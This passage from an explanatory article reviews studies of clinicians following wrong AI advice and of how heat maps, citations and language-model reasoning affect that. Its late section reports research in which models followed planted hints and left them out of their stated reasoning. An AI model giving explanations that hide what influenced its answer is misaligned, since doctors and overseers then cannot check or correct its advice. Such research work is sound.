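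Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by giving the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The pathologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But their average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown. When they did switch to a wrong answer, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. This difference in error could be partly chance, because there were only 19 such cases in each group.

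A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of a busy hospital, which comes from the number of patients waiting. Cusacovich and colleagues looked at how many cases each doctor had seen in the previous two hours. The AI seemed to help less after a busy spell, but this result was not significant either.

### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, argue that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the effect of wrong information, not necessarily a bias towards computers. They argue that the same information from a human colleague would also have misled the physicians.

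To settle this, researchers need to know how often doctors are wrong on their own, with wrong advice from an AI, and with the same wrong advice from a person. In the invented results below, wrong AI advice does equal harm in two hospitals, but for different reasons.

| Error rate | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong advice from an AI | 45% | 45% |
| Same advice from a colleague | 43% | 25% |

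In hospital A, doctors give too much weight to advice in general, and telling them to distrust computers would address only 2 of the 25 points. In hospital B, the computer accounts for 20 of the 25 points.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of which was inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly worse, whichever label it carried. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not.

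This supports Zwaan and her colleagues, and looks more like hospital A.

Gaube and colleagues deliberately kept the advice the same under each label, so their experiment isolated the effect of what physicians believe about the source. It could not detect the effect of differences in content and style between an AI's advice and a colleague's. A language model can write three polished paragraphs supporting a wrong diagnosis within seconds, while a colleague might hesitate or admit that she has seen only two such patients. Even if a wrong AI and a wrong colleague are equally persuasive, the AI may repeat its mistake in hundreds of hospitals.

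Following wrong advice may not always be a bias. In an earlier paper, Alberdi and colleagues argue that behaviour that looks like complacency may often result from complex decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a trainee knows that she is right about 64% of eardrums and that the software is right about 86%. If she has no further evidence about a particular ear, it is reasonable for her to adopt the software's answer, even though doing so will sometimes lead her to a wrong one. She would be showing automation bias if she saw clear evidence against the software's answer and discounted it.

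Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice evidence that an AI's advice was wrong. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an unfamiliar disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

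The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

Part of the reason may be that acting on the labels made them look correct. With those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, but only 14 of the other 30. A physician who looked only at who recovered would see the AI's prediction come true. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare the two groups' recovery rates among only the patients who had received the drug. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

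This experiment fits the definition of automation bias better than most of the others, because the physicians could see the evidence against the AI. But Vinas and colleagues did not test what would have happened if a senior doctor had assigned the labels. The physicians also knew nothing else about the patients, whereas a hospital doctor would have test results and a medical history to check a label against.

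### Rejecting right advice

In the eardrum study, participants lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 1,530 cases they were wrong alone and then saw the right diagnosis, and in 746 of those they kept their wrong answer. They gave up less than a quarter as many right answers, 174, because of wrong advice, though the inconsistency between the study's tables affects the 746 as well. Participants diagnosed 75% of the photographs correctly, compared with the 86% they would have got right by copying the AI every time.

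The pathologists also rarely switched to agree with an AI that had contradicted them. They crossed the 25% threshold to do so in only 67 of the 560 assisted estimates.

Doctors may fail to benefit from a language model even when they can ask it anything. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviewed, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have read the right answer and rejected it, and others may never have asked a question that would have produced it, but the scores alone don't show how often each happened.

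Making doctors more sceptical of AI can reduce over-reliance, but it can also lead them to reject right advice. In the eardrum study, right advice led participants to correct 784 mistakes, while wrong advice led them to give up 174 right answers. A warning that halved both effects would have saved 87 right answers but left 392 more mistakes uncorrected. It would do more good than harm only if the AI were wrong much more often, or if doctors could be sceptical mainly when it was wrong.

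### From planted errors to real patients

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital should tolerate. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the recommendations that one group received. The assistant in Madrid was wrong in more than a third of consultations, and the simulated mammography system in 12 of 50 readings. To estimate the harm in practice, one has to multiply three numbers:

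harmful changes = share of cases with wrong advice × share of those the doctor would get right alone × share of those right answers she gives up

The AI in the eardrum study was wrong in 14% of cases, which led to about 32 harmful changes per 1,000 cases (14% × 41% × 54%). If it had been wrong in 2% of cases and the other two percentages had stayed the same, there would have been about 4 per 1,000.

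The other two numbers might change, however, because highly accurate automation tends to increase automation bias, as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes. If the AI was wrong in 2% of cases, and participants gave up 90% of their right answers in those cases, there would be about 7 harmful changes per 1,000. That is still far fewer than 32, although each error would be harder to catch. The second number could also rise, because the rarer errors might involve patients whom doctors find easy to diagnose.

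Other features of the experiments could make clinicians seem more or less likely to follow wrong advice than they are in practice. Participants in most of these studies could not examine the patient or order a test, whereas a real GP might discover a wrong diagnosis when the blood results came back. But the participants also knew that researchers were studying their answers, and nobody interrupted them to ask about another patient.

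Evidence from actual care is mixed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

The Swedish mammography trial was more reassuring. If radiologists had missed many cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have caused symptoms before the next screening. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists also found a larger share of the cancers with AI (80.5% compared with 73.8%), without raising more false alarms. The AI could still have led radiologists to dismiss some real cancers, because these overall results don't separate the cancers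 it helped them find from those it made them miss.

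## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Supporters of explanations hope that when an AI is wrong, its explanation will look wrong too, and clinicians will reject the advice. To test this, researchers have to give clinicians wrong advice and show only some of them an explanation. Many experiments on medical explanations do only one of these, so they test something slightly different.

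### A biased model and its heat maps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online vignette study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The patients in the vignettes all had acute respiratory failure. Participants saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

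Participants judged the first two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. In the next six, they saw an AI's rating for each diagnosis. The ratings came from a standard model in three of these cases and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. For example, one biased model always predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, and another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

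The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy to 61.7% without heat maps and 63.9% with them. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy fell mainly because participants diagnosed diseases the patients did not have, which lowered specificity.

Heat maps did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy with the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). They may have done nothing, or they may have recovered more than half of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, but they probably did not recover the full loss. The result also gives little support to the fear that heat maps worsen over-reliance, since accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher with them.

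The University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient without pneumonia whose heat map highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, and areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered such maps an obvious warning and had expected participants to stop relying on the model.

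Part of the reason may be that 66.7% of the participants did not know an AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, as reported in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. To recognise the fault from a red patch over a collarbone, a clinician also had to know that bones look thinner in older people and guess that the model was using age as a substitute for disease. A radiologist might have managed this more easily than the participants, who treat hospital patients but do not specialise in reading X-rays. The participants also saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to notice that the model seemed to find pneumonia in every patient over 80. The trial did not test which of these reasons mattered most.

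### Marking the disease or showing similar cases

Better explanations might help more. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) analyzed how 222 physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which sometimes included annotations marking where the disease was visible. Annotations raised the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7 points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, although annotations seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

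All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a physician who accepted every annotation would have had a perfect score. The study shows that a good annotation can help non-specialists see what is there, but it does not test whether they would reject an annotation drawn around healthy tissue.

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) included wrong advice in *Care to Explain?*, published in the journal Radiology. They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read chest X-rays with a simulated AI. The researchers compared local explanations, which marked the important part of the patient's own X-ray, with global explanations, which showed similar X-rays from earlier patients. The physicians' accuracy was as follows:

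| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations did better when the AI was right, but neither kind protected physicians well when it was wrong. Physicians who agreed with the AI also decided faster with local explanations, whether or not the AI was right. This saves time when the advice is correct, but leaves physicians less time to notice a mistake.

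The experiment compared two kinds of explanation but did not test advice alone, so it cannot show how many wrong diagnoses the physicians would have accepted without an explanation.

### Heat maps on bone X-rays

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI had performed well on its own test images but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, which came from an Australian hospital. Participants first judged each image alone, then with a Grad-CAM heat map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and percentage confidence.

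| Average accuracy | Alone | After heat map | After AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, all participants | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong, all participants | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was right, the whole gain in accuracy came from the diagnosis, not the heat maps. Most of the loss when it was wrong occurred before participants saw the diagnosis. In examinations that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after the heat map, from about 66% to 58%, then rose to 72% with the diagnosis. Some maps may have drawn attention away from the fracture.

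Rainey and colleagues showed every participant the heat map before the diagnosis, which limits what we can learn from the study about rejecting advice. Participants had no diagnosis to check the map against when they first saw it, and no one saw the diagnosis alone. Participants could also use their own devices, and 43% read the X-rays on a mobile phone. Small fractures are hard to see on a phone, which may help explain why accuracy was so low throughout.

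### Explanations for drug doses

Cinà and colleagues argued that doctors can make more sense of a list of patient data than of a heat map. There is still little evidence that such lists help doctors reject wrong advice.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two treatments for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's suggested doses changed what they prescribed. Adding a simple explanation of which patient data mattered most did not increase the AI's influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how much the explanations affected their prescriptions.

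The same researchers tested unsafe advice a year later, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye trackers in a simulated hospital room. They chose doses before and after seeing an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe and came with four types of explanation. The physicians looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed something odd. But they did not look at the explanations appreciably more when the dose was unsafe, which is when explanations should be most useful.

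Clinicians may not have needed explanations to reject the wrong advice. An intensive care doctor who sees a dangerously high recommended dose can compare it with the patient's blood pressure and with what she would normally give. A list of the inputs that moved the dose up or down would add little.

Naiseh and colleagues came closer to testing acceptance directly in a study of chemotherapy prescribing, one of ten studies reviewed in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024). The 41 participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In earlier interviews by Naiseh's team, physicians and pharmacists said they skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slowed them down. Some used explanations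 mainly to confirm what they already thought.

### Shuffling the reasons

If clinicians ignore explanations, replacing good ones with nonsense should make no difference. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight clinicians in China. The AI recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

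The clinicians went through 40 cases three times, with at least a week between rounds. Their doses differed from the reference dose by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw its explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the explanation always came in the last round.

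For ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but scrambled the explanation, without telling the clinicians, by pairing each patient's data with the wrong contributions. For instance, a high blood glucose might have been listed as a reason to give less insulin. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the junior clinicians.

This suggests that clinicians respond to what an explanation contains, so a bad one can make good advice less useful. The evidence is weak, because the experiment was tiny and its measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. A clinician who gave the right dose but felt less sure about it would have scored lower. The researchers also changed only the explanations, so the experiment does not show whether a good explanation would have helped clinicians spot a wrong dose.

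The way He and colleagues produced the good explanations raises another problem. They fitted each explanation by minimising roughly this sum:

mismatch with the model's outputs + λ × conflict with medical knowledge

A larger λ makes the explanation agree more with doctors, though it may then match the model less well. In one case, staff had cut a patient's lunchtime insulin from 6 to 3 units the day before, and his glucose after lunch had then risen. In the original explanation, this combination counted as a reason to lower the dose, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added their medical constraints, it counted as a reason to raise the dose.

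Specialists judged the revised explanations correct more often (74.3% of items, up from 52.5%), although the insulin model had not changed. If the model did respond wrongly to that combination, the revision would have hidden a fault that the original explanation exposed. An explanation cannot help a doctor reject wrong advice if its designers have removed the parts that would have looked wrong to her.

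### Thirteen studies of performance

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

This count doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, because most performance measures combine cases where the advice is right with cases where it is wrong. Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans. In 20 of them her own reading is wrong and the AI's is right, and in 5 the reverse is true. When they disagree, she switches to the AI's answer 60% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, whoever is right.

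Without explanations, the clinician gains 12 correct answers from the AI's advice and loses 3 by following wrong advice. With explanations, she gains 16 and loses 4. A study would report that explanations helped because her net gain rose from 9 to 12, even though she became worse at rejecting wrong advice.

Some studies in the review analyzed right and wrong advice separately. In three, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong, because they led clinicians to accept its mistakes. In two others, explaining incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. Jackson and colleagues note that this could help clinicians reject the advice, but clinicians can trust the AI less without correcting the diagnosis.

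Expertise may also matter. In one study, explanations helped experts when the AI's recommendation had low certainty, but did not help non-experts. This is plausible, since experts have more knowledge to check an explanation against. If the finding holds more widely, it would count against the common hope that clinical AI will help less experienced clinicians the most.

The review covers many kinds of task and explanation, so its totals do not show how likely any particular explanation is to work. Only two of its 45 studies took place in real clinical care, and 12 used simulated AI systems whose advice the researchers controlled.

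### What clinicians want and what they do

In Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 88% of the 33 participants agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. The survey describes them as physicians, though 15% were medical students. They compared eight forms of explanation, including heat maps, boxes around the disease, written reports and chatbots, and saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each. Across all eight forms, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses.

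Participants found heat maps harder to understand than no explanation, giving them an average rating of 2.7 out of 5 compared with 3.2. They preferred a box combined with a report, which they rated at 4.2, but 32% of their diagnoses with it were false and another 20% were partly false. Each form of explanation had only two examples, so differences between the forms may partly reflect how hard those X-rays were.

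*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between opinions and decisions. Ten UK radiologists used a simulated AI to judge how far lung cancers had spread. The researchers altered one of the three recommendations each radiologist saw, to create disagreement. The radiologists said each of three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt the AI, and they found the explanations useful for confirming or challenging its advice. But only one radiologist changed a patient's stage after seeing an explanation. All ten radiologists are also listed as authors, which makes their favourable ratings less convincing.

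Explanations can also lower trust without changing decisions. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, had 20 radiologists assess lung nodules on seven CT scans. For half of the radiologists, the AI listed each nodule's size, solidity, margin and location alongside its estimate of whether the nodule was cancerous. Their trust in the AI fell significantly, possibly because the listed features did not always seem to support the estimate. Yet they revised their assessments about as often as the radiologists who saw no list.

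To tell whether explanations make its staff safer, a hospital has to count how often staff reject wrong advice. It can't tell by asking whether they like the explanations or trust the software more.

### When checking is easier than solving

One theory is that explanations often fail because they don't make the AI's answer easier to check. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Finding the way out of a maze, for example, can take minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

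Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five experiments with 731 participants, they varied the difficulty of the maze and of checking the explanation. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was difficult and the explanation made checking much easier. When the maze was easy, people could solve it themselves and an explanation made little difference.

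The participants weighed the effort of checking against the effort of solving the maze and the benefit of a correct answer. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task alone, accepting the AI's answer may be sensible, at least when a mistake would do little harm.

Some explanations make medical software's advice easy to check. If software outlines a polyp during a colonoscopy, the doctor can decide in seconds whether the outlined tissue is a polyp. A heat map over the lower lung helps less, because she still has to tell pneumonia from fluid herself. If software reports that a scan is normal, she may have to search the whole scan to check the report.

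The biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' trial is a difficult case for the theory. Anyone could quickly see when a heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs, which showed that the model had a bad reason for its answer. But the patient might still have had pneumonia, and the clinician had to read the X-ray and the laboratory results to find out. By Fok and Weld's standard, the map did little to help clinicians verify the diagnosis.

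The maze experiments used members of the public. None of the clinical experiments described here varied the effort of checking while keeping the advice the same, so they did not test the theory directly, though it fits some of their results. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for being right. Doctors have much stronger reasons to be right than people solving mazes online, but they also have other patients waiting, which limits the time they can spend checking.

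### Empty reasons

An explanation might also persuade people simply because it looks like a reason. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), a researcher asked people at a university photocopier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

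Psychologists call this a placebic explanation, because it has the form of a reason but not the content. It stopped working for a larger request, to copy 20 pages. With that request, 24% of people agreed when given no reason, 24% when given the empty reason and 42% when given the real one. People apparently paid more attention when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used an app that recommended meals with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They reported trusting the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. The study was small and didn't measure whether people followed bad recommendations.

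These participants were not clinicians choosing treatments. The chemotherapy study is consistent with the same effect, since explanations made practitioners more likely to accept advice but didn't help them find the errors. But its explanations had real content, which may have persuaded people more than the mere presence of an explanation did. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis with no explanation, a real explanation, or an empty one such as "the model identified features consistent with pneumonia".

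Two of the clinical results are evidence against the idea that any explanation works as well as another. Clinicians did not follow the biased model more when its heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs than when it showed no heat maps. Scrambled explanations for insulin doses also worked less well than the originals. But this second result may not apply to empty explanations, since doctors may have objected to the scrambled ones because they contradicted what the doctors knew, which an empty explanation would not do.

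### Overrating one's own understanding

People also tend to think they understand things better than they do. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write the explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

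The illusion of understanding could make explanations harmful even when they are accurate. A doctor who reads that lactate added 12 points to a patient's sepsis risk may feel that she knows how the model treats lactate, and stop looking for cases where the model is wrong. Babic and colleagues warned of a similar problem, which they called "ersatz understanding".

Chromik and colleagues found signs of the illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). In two studies, one with 40 participants and one with 107 online workers, they showed people without technical training SHAP explanations for individual predictions. Participants rated how well they understood the model, then answered questions about how it would behave. After answering, they were less confident that they understood it.

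Evidence from clinicians is only indirect. In the insulin study by He and colleagues, clinicians' average confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without AI to 7.8 when they saw the recommended dose and 8.5 when they also saw an explanation. Senior clinicians became more confident even though their accuracy barely changed. But these ratings measured clinicians' confidence in their own doses, not how well they thought they understood the model. A direct test would be to have them predict what dose the model would give if the patient's glucose were higher, then compare their accuracy with how well they had expected to do.

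## Language models that give reasons and citations

A heat map or a list of SHAP values comes from a separate program, but a language model writes its own explanation in the same prose as its answer. If the emergency doctor asked one about her feverish patient, it might reply that fever, cough and crackles at the right lung base favour pneumonia, and that the absence of swollen ankles makes heart failure less likely. She can check some of this against her own examination. If she heard no crackles, she knows the text is wrong about him.

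The reasons a language model gives are an argument for its diagnosis, and it can write an equally fluent argument for a wrong one. Sánchez suspected that checking such an argument takes about as much work as making the diagnosis. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled even physicians with AI training, but the trial did not compare advice with and without reasoning.

### Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning

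Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 US radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist read 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge and typed in a diagnosis for each. A case consisted of a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

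The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The plain answer was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed the five most likely conditions, with a short justification for each. The chain of thought gave step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

| | Plain answer | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
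|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was right from those where it was wrong. Only the chain-of-thought group did significantly better than the group without AI. It also did better than the plain-answer group by 7.2 points, a barely significant difference (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

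### Did the reasoning help them catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think the chain of thought worked because it helped radiologists notice when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists did follow wrong advice at least twice as often with the differential diagnosis as with the chain of thought. But they followed it about as often with the plain answer as with the chain of thought, so the explanation does not fit that comparison.

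Most of the 7.2-point lead came from cases where GPT-4 was right, so a radiologist who followed it was right too. The chain of thought had the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, and the average radiologist who saw it got at least 14.5 of those right (16 × 90.8%). The plain answer was right in 15 cases, and the average radiologist who saw it got at most 13.5 of those right (15 × 90.1%). This difference of about one case in 20 accounts for 5 of the 7.2 points, and none of it came from radiologists catching GPT-4's errors.

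Part of that difference arose because GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. To remove this advantage, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, and the chain of thought no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this also removes the cases where the AI's help mattered most. When they kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain-of-thought group still did better than the plain-answer group.

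The reasoning may therefore have had its own effect, probably by making correct advice more convincing. Radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis about as often when the reasoning behind it was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning, the errors should have made at least some radiologists hesitate.

The results for the differential diagnosis are harder to explain. In three of the seven cases where the model's first suggestion was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop thinking of other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete, but that would not explain why they preferred the first option to the second. Radiologists may also have made some of the same mistakes without the list, but the experiment did not measure this.

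The groups were small, and the chain of thought was wrong in only four cases, so a different four could have produced quite a different rate. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a list of diagnoses is a worse format than a reasoned answer, but little evidence that reasoning protects doctors from wrong advice.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

A citation should be easier to check than an argument, because the source exists independently of the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (preprint, August 2026). They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages and passes them to a language model. The model answers the question and lists the passages it used.

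Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The physicians' relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so they were about equally good at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. But both rates depended heavily on whether a physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

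| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, but almost always kept it when no citation did.

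Trusting the citations was still reasonable. In the 144 cases in the first column, CORA was right 121 times, and physicians gained 93 right answers and lost 15. They were arguably too suspicious when no citation seemed to help. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 cases, but they accepted only 17 of its corrections. The danger is that a physician who sees a supportive passage cannot tell whether her case is one of the 23 that CORA got wrong.

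Chanda and colleagues think many misleading passages are about the right disease or drug but do not show that the answer is correct. For example, a model might recommend doxycycline to a pregnant woman with rosacea and cite a guideline that says doxycycline works for rosacea. The guideline is real and the claim is true, but doctors generally avoid the drug in pregnancy. A doctor who checks only whether the source mentions doxycycline and rosacea would find that it does.

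These figures do not prove that supportive citations cause physicians to accept wrong answers, because the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. They were told to ignore whether they believed it, but those who found it convincing may still have been more likely to rate the passages as supportive. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer may also have been more likely both to see support and to switch. The 34.8% rests on only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%.

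No physician saw CORA's answer without citations, so the study cannot show whether citations made physicians more or less likely to follow wrong advice overall. Some of the 11.8-point gain may have come from physicians thinking about the question a second time.

The study may also overstate how well people use citations, because its physicians had to rate every passage and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. On the other hand, the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook. A passage might persuade a doctor more if she could see that it came from a guideline she trusts.

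### Does the model say what influenced it?

A doctor who reads a chain of thought may assume that it records how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually test whether it does by adding a cue to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer. If the answer changes but the cue doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning omits something that influenced the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that models' explanations could leave out a cue that had steered their answers. Newer reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, mention such cues more often. But *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that their rate of mentioning the cues they used was often below 20%.

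*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. One older cue no longer worked. The models hardly ever chose B wrongly when B was the right answer to every example question in the prompt. But when the researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" and B was wrong, ChatGPT chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half the cases, but followed it no less often than ChatGPT did.

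A plain hint is an odd test, because a model that believes the user is partly doing what its developers trained it to do. But similar statements occur in medicine. A doctor may type "I think this is asthma, what should I do?", or a wrong diagnosis may pass from one hospital note to the next until it looks like an established fact.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of misleading statement on 8,627 medical questions. One was an invented clinical finding that favoured a wrong option, and the other was a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time with the invented finding and 49% with the bare assertion. The assertion swayed it most when it seemed to come from an authority and hardly at all when it seemed to come from the patient.

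The study also distinguished a reasoning model's trace, which it writes before answering, from its visible response. The user normally reads only the visible response, which may contain a shorter explanation. For two open models, whose full traces anyone can read, only 2% to 19% of traces omitted the misleading statement. Visible responses omitted it far more often. GPT-5.4's visible responses omitted the bare assertion in 87% of cases and the invented finding in 52%.

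A doctor using a commercial model usually reads the visible response rather than the more informative reasoning trace, because the companies behind the leading models withhold the full trace. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another language model look for answers that misleading statements had influenced. With an open model's trace and guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. From visible responses, it never caught more than 32%.

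Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's explanation leaves out a hint that influenced its answer. The explanation may still be a true, though incomplete, account of the model's other reasons. If the hint led the model to use a rash it had missed, and the rash does suggest measles, then "the rash suggests measles" is part of the explanation. The omission still matters to a doctor, because the hint could be an old diagnosis in the notes. She might know that the diagnosis was a mistake, but she cannot correct for it if the explanation leaves out that the model relied on it.

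### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

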